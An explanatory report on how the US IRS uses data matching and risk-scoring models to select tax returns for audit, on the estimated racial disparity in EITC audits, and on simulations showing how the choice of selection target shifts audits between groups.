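# Who gets checked when governments automate oversight: risk scoring in tax and benefit enforcement

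## How tax and benefit agencies choose whom to check

Tax and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than they can examine, so they use data matching, fixed rules and statistical models to choose the small share they check. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 of the individual returns filed for 2014. It does not record taxpayers' race or use race as an input to its selection systems. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS nevertheless audits Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers.

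The racial gap is widest among people who claim a credit for low earners, where a computer makes most of the selections. Claimants who file identical returns get the same treatment whatever their race, so the explanation has to lie in the steps of the selection process.

### From return to audit

An audit is an agency's examination of a single return; benefit offices call it a check or an investigation. Agencies match records before they apply any model. Employers report each worker's pay to the IRS, banks report interest, and an IRS system called the Automated Underreporter compares those reports with tax returns to find people who declared less. Much of what matching finds never leads to an audit. The IRS corrects arithmetic mistakes and plainly ineligible claims, such as one for a dependent child who is too old, without opening one. Audits mostly deal with the remaining claims, where the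 records raise doubts but aren't enough to show whether the claim is valid.

The agency next applies fixed rules, which are yes-or-no tests that someone wrote in advance, such as whether another return has claimed the same child. Returns that fail a test go on to a model, which gives each a risk score, a number meant to estimate how likely an audit is to find an error or how much money it would bring in. The agency sorts the returns by score and starts at the top. Where it stops depends on how many cases its staff can handle, so a return that would be audited one year might not be in a year with fewer staff.

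In some IRS programmes, examiners then go through the high-ranking returns and pick the items to question. In others, nobody reviews the computer's selection before a letter goes out. About 70% of IRS audits in recent years have been correspondence audits, in which the agency writes to ask for proof of a particular item and generally disallows the item if no proof arrives by the deadline. The rest involve a meeting with an examiner.

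Benefit agencies follow much the same sequence, but they check claims instead of returns. Tax agencies also check some benefit claims, because governments pay some benefits through the tax system. The IRS selection system that outsiders know best is used to choose which claims for one of these benefits to check.

### The Dependent Database

The benefit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which low and middle earners claim on their tax return. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference. Of the 24 million filers who claimed it in 2023, almost 21 million received money beyond their income tax bill, according to ITEP (2026), a US tax research institute. Only people with earnings from work qualify, and IRS rules exclude wages earned while in prison. As earnings rise, the credit grows, levels off and then falls to zero. It also varies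 with the number of children, and for 2014 the maximum ranged from $496 for a claimant without children to $6,143 for one with three or more.

A child counts toward the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) only if the child is related to the claimant, which includes grandchildren, siblings, nieces and nephews, and has lived with the claimant for more than half the year. The child must generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. Tie-breaker rules decide between two adults who both qualify. An adult who helps support an unmarried partner's child from an earlier relationship cannot claim that child. These rules are hard to follow and hard to verify, since employers and banks have no record of where a child lives. The improper payment rate, which covers credits paid to ineligible people and overpayments to eligible ones, rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan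 Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. The Center, a Washington think tank, adds that many of the errors are honest mistakes.

Since March 2000 the IRS has enforced these rules with a system called the Dependent Database. About three-quarters of the EITC audits of 2014 returns came from it. Congress made this possible in 1997 by letting the IRS use a federal register of child-support cases and giving it extra money for EITC enforcement, according to a privacy assessment of the system (IRS 2020).

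The outside records cover custody, birth and prison. The Federal Case Registry, which the federal health department compiles from state data, holds custody and child-support orders. It may include children whose parents divorced or who receive public assistance. Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links children to their birth parents, generally for children born after 1998. The Bureau of Justice Statistics supplies data on prisoners. According to an earlier IRS privacy assessment, *Dependent Database (DEPDB)* (2011), an examiner who enters a child's Social Security number can get back the numbers of the custodial and noncustodial parents, the presumed father and both birth parents.

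*Tax Enforcement* (2024) is the fullest public account of how the IRS turns all this into audits. It comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. IRS staff first run a model that sets how many audits of each type the agency will open each month and at which office. They can tune the model towards more revenue, fewer audits that find nothing, faster closure or a higher response rate, within the limits of staff hours and the supply of suspicious returns. In recent years they have tuned it towards revenue.

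The Dependent Database then applies its rules to the returns. The system flags a return if a register contradicts a claim about a child on it, and is less likely to do so if the register appears to confirm the claim. A second model scores the flagged returns, and the computer selects them from the highest score down until it has filled the planned workload.

From 2009 until 2024, that scoring model used 44 rules for predicting that an audit would change a return, each with a confidence value. It calculated a return's score from the sum of the values for the rules the return triggered and the number of those rules. GAO found that one return could trigger every rule that another triggered, plus others, and still score lower. This can happen with a simple average, where a return that triggers one rule worth 0.9 scores 0.9, but a return that also triggers a rule worth 0.5 scores 0.7. GAO also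 found risk scores elsewhere in the system that differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated since 2001.

The IRS replaced the scoring model in 2024 with one that uses newer machine learning, but it follows the same steps to select audits. Under *4.1.26 Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), the IRS staff manual chapter in force since January 2026, the agency selects most of these audits automatically by risk score, and the number depends on its resources. The published chapter has long passages blacked out. The IRS keeps its criteria confidential so that taxpayers cannot arrange their returns around them.

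The IRS conducts all of these audits by mail. It begins most of them before paying the refund, reasoning that money is very hard to recover once paid, and the credit stays frozen until the case closes. Claimants who don't respond lose the credit. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits closed because the taxpayer never responded.

### Three choices that decide who gets checked

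Someone has to decide whose affairs appear in data the agency can match, what the model should predict, and which flagged cases the agency has the resources to pursue. Each decision shifts audits from some people to others, even though nothing in this sequence refers to race or social class.

The first factor is how much reliable data the agency has, which differs between, for example, a salaried nurse and the part-owner of a property partnership. The nurse's employer reports her wages to the IRS and withholds tax from them. If she leaves half her pay off her return, the matching system will catch it. The partnership pays no income tax itself. Instead, each partner reports a share of its profit. The partnership also sends the IRS a form for each partner, but the owners or people who work for them often prepare the accounts behind that form. If those accounts understate the profit, the form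 and the partner's return can match even though both are wrong.

The IRS finds that compliance is higher where a third party reports the income, and higher still where someone also withholds the tax. Taxpayers misreported only about 1% of wages and salaries from 2014 to 2016, a figure cited in *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal policy group. Income with little or no outside reporting, much of it from sole proprietors, accounted for 47% of the individual income tax that the IRS projected would go unreported for 2022, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. Even that may understate underreporting by business owners. Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, suggested in 2021 that the true gap could be far larger if it counted sources that are harder to detect, including business income improperly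 passed through to individuals, according to CRFB's *Primer*.

All this shields people on modest wages as far as the wage goes, but an EITC claim also leads the IRS to match the claimant's family details against records that are patchy. Elzayn and colleagues found that birth records lacked the father's identity for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns, against 36.9% for other claimants, while mothers were missing at about equal rates. A father whose name is missing may meet every rule and still have no record to confirm it. The IRS concluded in 2011 that the custody register was not reliable enough to justify freezing refunds without an audit, but it kept using the register to choose whom to audit. In January 2025 the agency told GAO that it planned to review the reliability of both databases by that July.

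The second decision is the selection target, which is what the agency builds the model to predict. The Dependent Database targets wrongly claimed refundable credits, but it could target total tax owed instead. Suppose a contractor earns $150,000 but declares only $20,000, and so appears to qualify for the EITC. The law caps the credit, at about $6,000 in 2014, so the contractor cannot wrongly claim more than that. The tax on the hidden $130,000 would be several times as much. A parent who wrongly claims three children can reach the same cap with no other errors on the return. The two may therefore rank equally on wrongly claimed credits, even though the contractor owes far more total tax. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, switching the target from credits to total tax reversed which racial group of EITC claimants faced more audits.

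A model's target also depends on what the agency records as an error. The old scoring model predicted "change" or "no change" from past audits, and the IRS records a change when a taxpayer whose refund is frozen never replies. A model trained on such cases will partly predict who does not answer letters. This worried GAO because IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, and because the new model, in its pilot, again selected a high share of cases that closed without an adequate reply. IRS officials concede that some of the taxpayers who don't respond are probably eligible. They also say that earlier research did not point to large numbers of them, and that the resulting overstatement of error is about the same for Black taxpayers as for others. If they are right, the practice makes the audits look more successful than they are but does little to explain the racial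 gap.

Cost also affects who gets checked. A letter asking where a child lived takes little staff time, while an examination of a firm's books takes a trained examiner. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax administrations increasingly audit by mail, which is cheaper than meeting in person. It also finds that in-person audits generally make people report more honestly afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes have the opposite effect. The IRS plans the number of audits of each type in advance, so it weighs a parent's doubtful claim against those of other people claiming credits, not against a partnership's return, however much tax the partnership's owners have failed to pay.

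### What an agency can learn from its own checks

To judge whether a selection system picks the right people, an agency would need to know which of the people the system passed over were in error, but it learns the truth only about those it checks. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (the "labels" are the known outcomes from which a model learns).

Almost all IRS audits are operational audits, which the agency opens because it suspects something and often limits to the suspicious item. The IRS also conducts a few random audits through its National Research Program. It selects returns in set proportions from different parts of the population and checks almost every line. Random audits made up about 2% of audits of 2014 returns. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 random audits from five years.

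A small example shows why random checks are worth the trouble. Two groups have 10,000 people each, and 5% of each group is in error. The agency has checked group A at four times the rate of group B, choosing people more or less at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People in error | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
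| Estimated risk, counting unchecked people as compliant | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Estimated risk, using checked people only | 5% | 5% |

Suppose an analyst builds a model on the full list of 20,000 people and marks everyone without a recorded error as compliant. The model estimates the risk at 40 in 10,000 for group A and 10 in 10,000 for group B. If the agency divides next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to those risks, 800 go to group A and 200 to group B, as before, and the new results will seem to confirm the model. Checking people strictly in order of score, from the highest down, is worse. The agency would use all 1,000 checks on group A, find about 50 errors there and none in group B, and conclude that group B makes no errors.

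A model trained only on the checked cases avoids this mistake, since 40 errors out of 800 checks and 10 out of 200 are both 5%. This works here because the agency picked people at random within each group, which real agencies do not do. If inspectors had instead used good tips to choose the 200 people in group B and found 20 errors, the same method would put the group's risk at 10%, twice the true figure. An analyst who has only operational audits cannot tell whether a group makes more errors or the agency was better at choosing whom to check in that group.

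Random audits can measure the error rate in each group. If the agency picked 1,000 people at random from each, it would find about 50 errors per group, and each estimated rate would fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one 19 times out of 20. But random audits are expensive, which is why the IRS does so few. Even a line-by-line examination misses some underreporting, and Elzayn and colleagues note that the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes. Random audits are therefore a better guide to errors among EITC claimants than among the rich.

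### Three meanings of unequal scrutiny

Whether the agency in the example treats group A unfairly depends on the comparison used, and people often switch comparisons when they argue about audits.

- Does the agency check one group more often? Yes: it checks 8% of group A and 2% of group B, a disparity of four to one.
- Does it check people with the same error at the same rate, whichever group they belong to? No. It reaches 40 of the 500 people in error in group A and 10 of the 500 in group B.
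- Do its checks find errors equally often in both groups? Yes, 5% of the time in each.

An agency that watched only its success rate would see nothing wrong here, while group A bore four-fifths of the checks.

An agency can also treat like cases alike and still get unequal results across groups. Suppose 10% of group C and 5% of group D are in error, and that in both groups the agency checks a fifth of the people in error and 1% of everyone else. It then checks 2.9% of group C and 1.95% of group D, and the checks find an error 69% of the time in C and 51% in D. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. The success rate of checks in a group equals the share of its errors that the agency reaches, times the group's error rate, divided by the share of the group that it checks. If two groups have different error rates, any system that finds errors at all must therefore leave them unequal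 in at least one of the share of people checked, the share of errors reached and the success rate of checks.

The IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that find no substantial error. Its officials take a low rate as a sign of fairness because it means that fewer compliant people receive letters. GAO asked the agency to calculate the rate with and without the cases in which the taxpayer never replied. The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 it said it would bring the separate figures to its annual review that June. But the no-change rate does not measure whether people with similar errors are equally likely to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues could test this because they had data from the random audits. They estimated that among EITC claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often than others.

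## Audit records: how much more often Black taxpayers are audited in the United States

The IRS knows which returns it audits but not the race of the people who filed them, so researchers have to estimate audit rates by race. Researchers outside the agency first did this by comparing counties and states. Elzayn and colleagues, a team of academics and government economists, later used data on 148 million individual returns for 2014, of which the IRS had picked about 780,000 for operational audits. They estimated each filer's race from name and address. The first version of their paper appeared in January 2023, and the final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2025.

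### Evidence from counties and states

Bloomquist (2019), a former IRS economist, estimated how heavily the IRS audited each county for tax years 2012 to 2015. The estimates apply the agency's published national audit rates, for EITC claimants and for other filers by income, to the published number of such returns in each county. The ten counties with the highest estimates, eight of them in Mississippi, had an estimated 4.6 audits per 100 taxpayers over the four years, compared with 2.5 in the ten lowest. In the top ten, 79% of residents were nonwhite, nearly all of them Black, and 51% of taxpayers claimed the EITC. In the bottom ten, 7% of residents were nonwhite and 10% of taxpayers claimed the credit.

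These figures were estimates, not counts of real audits. Bloomquist assigned every claimant the same chance of an audit wherever they lived, so the estimates could reflect only how many people in a county claimed the credit and what everyone else earned. If claimants in Mississippi faced a higher risk than claimants in Ohio, this method would have missed it.

Two years later, real audit records filled part of that gap. After the news organisation ProPublica published Bloomquist's estimates, a member of Congress asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, to investigate. TIGTA's *The Earned Income Tax Credit Examination Compliance Strategy Can Be Improved* (2021) reported that the IRS appeared to audit EITC claims at disproportionate rates in certain Southern states. Mississippi, which has the highest share of Black residents of any state, ranked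 in the middle for the number of EITC claims, but the IRS audited a larger share of claims there than in any other state (The Washington Times, 2021). Georgia and Louisiana also had high audit rates. The number of claimants in a state therefore could not fully explain the pattern.

TIGTA found that the audits matched the returns that IRS filters had flagged, and it recommended extra taxpayer education in the states with "disproportionate error rates". The IRS declined, saying it already had an extensive outreach programme. TIGTA's evidence doesn't establish that people in states such as Mississippi make more mistakes. The match shows that the IRS followed its own filters, but a flag records only a suspicion, and many flags rely on family registers that have gaps. State averages also can't show whether Black and white claimants within Mississippi face the same audit risk.

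### Inferring race from a name and an address

Comparing individuals requires some estimate of each filer's race. Elzayn and colleagues used a standard method called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which gives the probability that a person is Black from three clues: first name, surname and neighbourhood. It multiplies the clues together:

P(Black | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

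The same product is then calculated for non-Black people, and the two are compared. To use invented numbers, suppose that 12.2% of the population is Black, that a filer's first name is five times as common among Black people as among others, that the surname is twice as common, and that Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the filer's neighbourhood. Before the names and neighbourhood are considered, the odds that the filer is Black are about 0.14 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 5, 2 and 3 gives about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%.

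The first-name frequencies came from mortgage applications, the surname frequencies from the 2010 census, and the neighbourhood figures from census surveys of "block groups", which typically hold 600 to 3,000 people. All three kinds of data were available for 73% of returns, and the team used whatever it had for the rest. Treasury economists handled the names and addresses and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. On a joint return, the estimate refers to the spouse listed first. The data sources count Hispanic people and people who report more than one race as non-Black, so the term "non-Black" here covers more than white people.

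Multiplying the clues is correct only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. If a first name is popular mainly in certain neighbourhoods, the name and the address carry some of the same information, which the method counts twice. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the analysis using only neighbourhood, which avoids the assumption, and found much the same audit gap. They also got similar results when they dropped the returns with missing clues.

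The average estimated probability that a filer was Black was 12.2%, the same as the Census Bureau's estimate of the Black share of the population in 2014. The estimates are more certain for most filers who are not Black, with 77% of all filers given a probability of 10% or less. Only 4.4% had a probability of 90% or more, equal to about a third of the expected number of Black filers. An analyst who counted only this group would therefore miss most Black taxpayers and include only people with distinctive names in heavily Black neighbourhoods.

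### Two estimates from the same audits

Elzayn and colleagues used the probabilities directly, instead of assigning each person a race, in two ways. The first is a weighted average. A filer with a 0.8 probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one when calculating each group's audit rate. The second is a regression that fits a straight line to audits plotted against the probability of being Black. The line's slope gives the difference in audit rate between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1.

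In a hypothetical population of 10,000, 1,000 people each have a 0.8 probability of being Black and 9,000 each have a probability of 0.05. The IRS audits 2% of the first group (20 people) and 0.5% of the second (45 people). The expected number of Black people is 800 + 450 = 1,250. The weighted count of audits of Black people is 0.8 × 20 + 0.05 × 45 = 18.25, a rate of 1.46%. For everyone else, it is 46.75 audits among 8,750 people, or 0.53%. The weighted average therefore puts the gap at about 0.93 percentage points. The regression puts it at 2.0 points, more than twice as much, because the audit rate rises by 1.5 points while the probability rises by 0.75 (1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2.0).

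The two answers differ because the 65 audits could have been split between Black and non-Black people in many ways. Each column below shows one split consistent with the same totals.

| Audit rate | Race makes no difference within a group | Group makes no difference within a race | Both make a difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, probability 0.8 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Non-Black, probability 0.8 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
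| Black, probability 0.05 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.45% |
| Non-Black, probability 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| True gap, in points | 0.93 | 2.0 | 1.46 |

The weighted average is right in the first column and the regression in the second. In the third, the truth lies between them. Elzayn and colleagues proved the general version of this. Write D for the true gap, Y for whether the IRS audits a return (1 or 0), B for whether the filer is Black (1 or 0) and b for the estimated probability. In a large sample, and provided the probabilities are accurate:

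Weighted average = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Regression slope = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the weighted average is too low and the slope is too high, so the true disparity lies between them. When both are negative, the true disparity still lies between them, but the weighted average is too high and the slope is too low.

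There are reasons to expect both to be positive. Black households have lower marriage rates, unmarried claimants may face more audits because of the rules on children, and a name and address don't fully reveal who is married. Audit rates would therefore differ by race even among people with the same estimated probability. The second condition may hold because some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names are worse off on average, and the IRS audits poorer people more over part of the income range.

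The bounds hold only if these conditions do. If the IRS in the example audited Black people half a point less often than non-Black people in the same group, the true gap would be 0.66 points, below both estimates. Without any conditions, Black people might have received anywhere from none to all of the 65 audits, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 5.2 points. Elzayn and colleagues report the same problem in the real data, where bounds without such conditions can't show which group the IRS audits more.

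### Checking the conditions against voter records

Until 1993, North Carolina required people to state their race when they registered to vote, and the question has been optional since. Treasury economists matched the state's public voter roll to tax records by name and address. They found a unique match for 47%, which gave them about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race was self-reported.

The estimated probabilities were close to the true shares. Of the people given a 30% chance of being Black, for instance, roughly 30% had described themselves as Black. The method seemed to underestimate the probabilities somewhat for EITC claimants. The team then measured the two covariances directly and found that both were positive. Among people with similar estimated probabilities, the IRS had audited Black voters more often than others, and within each race, audit rates rose with the estimated probability.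 There was less than a 1% chance of seeing such results if the covariances were not positive. The same was true for EITC claimants and after the team reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

For people who don't claim the EITC, the team couldn't establish the sign of the covariance that makes the slope an upper bound, and their true gap in the North Carolina records was slightly larger than the slope estimate. The slope estimate may also be too low for high earners and for married couples who claim the credit. These groups have small gaps, so the headline estimate doesn't depend much on them.

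A bigger worry is whether matched voters in one state represent all taxpayers. They are registered to vote and could be found at the address on their tax return. The team repeated the test in six other states that record voters' race and got similar results. However, far fewer people matched in those states, where the voter rolls were from 2023, nine years after the returns.

### The size of the gap

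The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. The weighted average gives the lower bound, with audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression gives the upper bound, a gap of 1.34 points. Both gaps are large compared with the overall audit rate of about 0.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the difference between the two estimates. Sampling error is small because there are so many returns, and the 95% confidence interval on the lower estimate runs from 0.81 to 0.82 points. If 12.2% of filers were Black, they received roughly 29% to 40% of the audits.

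| Tax year 2014 | Returns | Audit rate, all races | Estimated racial gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All taxpayers | 148.3 million | 0.53% | 0.81 to 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 28.3 million | 1.44% | 1.96 to 2.90 points |
| Everyone else | 120.0 million | 0.31% | 0.10 to 0.18 points |

Income alone doesn't account for the difference, because Black taxpayers had higher estimated audit rates throughout the income range. The gap was largest at incomes where people can qualify for the EITC.

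Correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by mail, accounted for 0.80 of the 0.81 percentage points in the gap. Black and non-Black taxpayers had nearly equal chances of an in-person audit. About 70% of the gap came from audits that began before the IRS had paid the refund. Among EITC claimants, audits selected through the Dependent Database accounted for 78.5% of the gap.

Unmarried men who claimed both the credit and dependants were the most affected. *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an account by Stanford's AI institute (HAI) of the first version of the research, gives their audit rates as 7.73% for Black men and 3.46% for others. For unmarried men without dependants, the rates were 5.66% and 2%, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. A single Black father who claimed the credit was nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black married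 couple who claimed it. The gaps among women and married couples were smaller in percentage points, but the IRS still audited Black taxpayers in these groups considerably more often than others.

Elzayn and colleagues concentrated on 2014 because nearly all audits of that year's returns had finished. They found comparable gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, so the result is not specific to 2014. It may not reflect current audits, however, because the IRS has since replaced its scoring model and now audits less. *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing, puts the audit rate for 2019 returns at 0.78% for EITC claimants and 0.29% overall. Those figures are as of March 2023, when the IRS could still open more audits of those returns. Lower audit rates would shrink the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between the races stayed the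 same.

### How much of the gap comes from claiming the credit

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more. Claimants filed 19% of returns for 2014 and received about half of the audits. Before 2023, this was the usual explanation for the racial gap in audit rates, but it is incomplete because Black claimants are also audited more often than non-Black claimants. The gap among claimants is wider in percentage points than the gap in the whole population.

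Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to the IRS auditing Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than other claimants, and 20% to 21% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often. The remaining 7% to 8% came from differences in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who don't claim it.

People often quote 78% instead of 70 to 73%. The 78% comes from the January 2023 version, which divided the gap into 78%, 14% and 8%. The Congressional Research Service repeated it in 2023, and GAO in 2024. The Congressional Research Service presents the 78% as a share of what is left after removing the 14%, but the three numbers add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the whole gap.

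The share of the audit gap attributed to differences among claimants depends heavily on how it is calculated. If Black taxpayers made up 12.2% of filers and 21% of claimants, the latter figure from Stanford HAI, then about 33% of Black taxpayers claimed the credit, against 17% of others. The lower estimate of the audit gap among claimants is just under 2 percentage points. Multiplying that gap by the Black claiming rate of 33% gives 0.64 points, or 79% of the total gap of 0.81 points, while multiplying it by the 17% rate for others gives 0.34 points, or 41%. Neither choice is wrong. The first is probably close to how the 78% figure was calculated, and the published version measures against the average claimant, which gives a result in between. Across all the methods they tried, Elzayn and colleagues got shares from 32% to 83%.

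The split also doesn't show which remedy would work best. Tom Hertz, an IRS economist who co-wrote the study, later led a follow-up inside the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, this preliminary work suggested that auditing Black and non-Black EITC claimants at the same rate would narrow the overall gap about as much as auditing claimants and non-claimants at the same rate. This is possible even though one component is more than three times the size of the other, because cutting all audits of EITC claimants by two-thirds would also shrink the gap between Black and non-Black claimants by two-thirds in percentage points, without changing the ratio of their audit rates.

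### Replications and other ethnic groups

Hertz told a research conference in June 2023 that the follow-up had replicated the gap and found it "relatively stable over time", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*. A month earlier, Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, had written to the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion, Shaw reports in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) also says that IRS and Treasury research confirmed the disparity. The IRS's acceptance of the result matters because it is the agency being criticized, but these confirmations are weaker tests of the method than they seem, since the government researchers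 also had to infer race and one of them had worked on the original study.

A 2024 working paper by Elena Derby, Connor Dowd and Jacob Mortenson provides a more independent check. Elzayn and colleagues note that the paper confirmed the audit gap in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments. These tenants are a narrow group, so their audit rates can't establish the size of the national gap, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss the gap as a product of guessing race from names.

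*Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) also tested BIFSG's guesses, by joining federal tax data to records that contain race and ethnicity. It found that BIFSG overstates the chance that a non-White person is White, and that estimates built on it understate the difference between White and non-White taxpayers in the EITC. This fits the North Carolina results, where the method's guesses were too low for claimants and the weighted average understated the audit gap.

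Using inferred race can also exaggerate disparities. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage studies in which analysts found larger racial gaps with inferred race than with the race borrowers had reported. The paper also shows that results can swing with the probability cut-off an analyst uses to assign people to a group, though Elzayn and colleagues set no such cut-off. The reason to trust their tax estimates is that they checked the direction of the error on tax records.

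Much less is known about other ethnic groups. In November 2023 the Congressional Research Service noted that no study had published separate results for different groups of non-Black taxpayers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity wrote in 2024 that the IRS audits Latino taxpayers at higher rates than everyone except Black taxpayers, but it gave no rates. If that is right, the gap between Black and white taxpayers is probably wider than the published gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers, because Latino taxpayers raise the non-Black average.

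In its defence, the IRS has said that unscrupulous tax preparers draw clients disproportionately from minority communities and file bad claims for them. The committee said it could not verify this claim. Hertz reported that leaving out the returns of preparers whom the IRS had identified as unscrupulous reduced the gap by about 21%, so most of it remained. According to IRS estimates given to the committee, Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used a high-risk preparer. For Hispanic taxpayers, the figures were 25% and 39%. If preparers were the main cause of the gap, one would expect Hispanic claimants to be audited at least as often as Black claimants.

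### The question of intent

None of these comparisons shows that anyone at the IRS meant to audit Black taxpayers more. Elzayn and colleagues are confident that the gap among EITC claimants does not come from treating people differently by race, because the selection of their returns is mostly automated and blind to race. Daniel Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, called intentional bias by IRS staff unlikely, according to Stanford HAI. The advisory committee said the disparity appeared to be an unintended consequence of outdated systems and policies, but called the resulting treatment unfair and unacceptable.

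Audit records can show who was audited, but not why officials preferred one rule or objective to another. Members of the research team saw information on how the IRS selects returns, but IRS policy limits what they may publish about it. The researchers built their own selection models and ran them on the randomly audited returns to find out which features of selection could produce the gap in audit rates.

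## Simulations on randomly audited returns: how the choice of target moves audits

To find out whom a different selection rule would have picked, researchers need to know what audits would have found on returns that nobody suspected. The IRS has that information for the roughly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that it audited at random. Researchers can apply a rule to what each return originally reported, without using the audit results, and then look up what the audits of the selected returns found. They can test any number of rules on the same returns.

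The IRS selects about 15,000 returns a year for random audits, at rates that vary by income and credits claimed, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Researchers weight each audited return by the number of returns it represents. For example, if the IRS sampled one in 5,000 returns from a group, each sampled return would count as 5,000. These weights let researchers estimate how a selection rule would distribute audits nationwide.

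### Two returns

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two returns. Return A claims credits for children and has a 90% chance of containing a $5,000 credit error. Return B reports a small business and has a 40% chance of omitting enough income to leave $30,000 of tax unpaid, including a $2,000 credit the filer should not have received. The expected amount is the chance of an error multiplied by its size.

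| What the agency ranks by | Return A | Return B | Which it audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% | A |
| Expected credit error | $4,500 | $800 | A |
| Expected total unpaid tax | $4,500 | $12,000 | B |

If there were 100 returns of each type, auditing all the A returns would find 90 errors worth $450,000. Auditing all the B returns would find only 40 errors, but they would be worth $1.2 million. It would also mean auditing 60 people who had made no errors, compared with 10 for the A returns, so an agency that judged itself by its no-change rate would still choose the A returns.

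The agency has to decide whether to count only errors in credits or all unpaid tax. It also has to decide whether its model should estimate the chance of an error (classification) or the expected amount (regression, which here includes any model that predicts a quantity, however complex). Researchers have mainly tested how the first choice shifts audits between racial groups and how the second shifts them between income groups.

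### Credits or total tax: the effect by race

Elzayn and colleagues simulated auditing 1.45% of the EITC claimants among the randomly audited taxpayers, about the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants. They ranked the returns once by total unpaid tax and once by only the combined errors in three refundable credits: the EITC, one for children and one for college costs.

For each target, the researchers first used an oracle, an imaginary selector with access to the true error on every return. No agency could build one, but it shows the effect of each target under perfect prediction. They then replaced the oracle with a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees that each sort returns by a series of yes-or-no questions. The model used the entries on the return and warning flags about dependants, but not race, sex, age or location. The researchers divided the returns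 into five parts and predicted the errors in each part with a model trained on the other four, so they never used a return's own audit result to predict its error.

| How the simulation ranks EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total unpaid tax (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
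| True credit errors (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% |

When the target is credit errors, the simulated audits fall more heavily on Black claimants, as the real ones do. When the target is total tax, other claimants face nearly four times the audit rate of Black claimants if the agency uses predictions, and about twice the rate if it uses the oracle. The table uses the weighted average, the lower of the two estimates of the racial gap. The higher estimate gives wider gaps in the same directions.

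This reversal occurs because an agency that audits 1.45% of claimants, starting with the largest underreported amounts, reaches only the extreme end of the range, where claimants are disproportionately not Black. Across the whole range, Black claimants still tend to underreport somewhat larger amounts than other claimants do.

Of the returns that the total-tax oracle selected, 86% underreported business income and 27% claimed a dependant who did not qualify. For the credit oracle, the shares were 27% and 80%. Returns selected by the total-tax oracle understated tax by $22,578 on average, against $9,595 for the credit oracle, because credits are capped and hidden income is not.

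The two kinds of error are spread differently by race. Examiners disallowed at least one dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate the reasons, but they suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because taxpayers cannot claim an unmarried partner's child. Similar shares of each group underreported business income, 16% of Black claimants and 18% of others. But about 0.21% of non-Black claimants were in the top 1% of business underreporters, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

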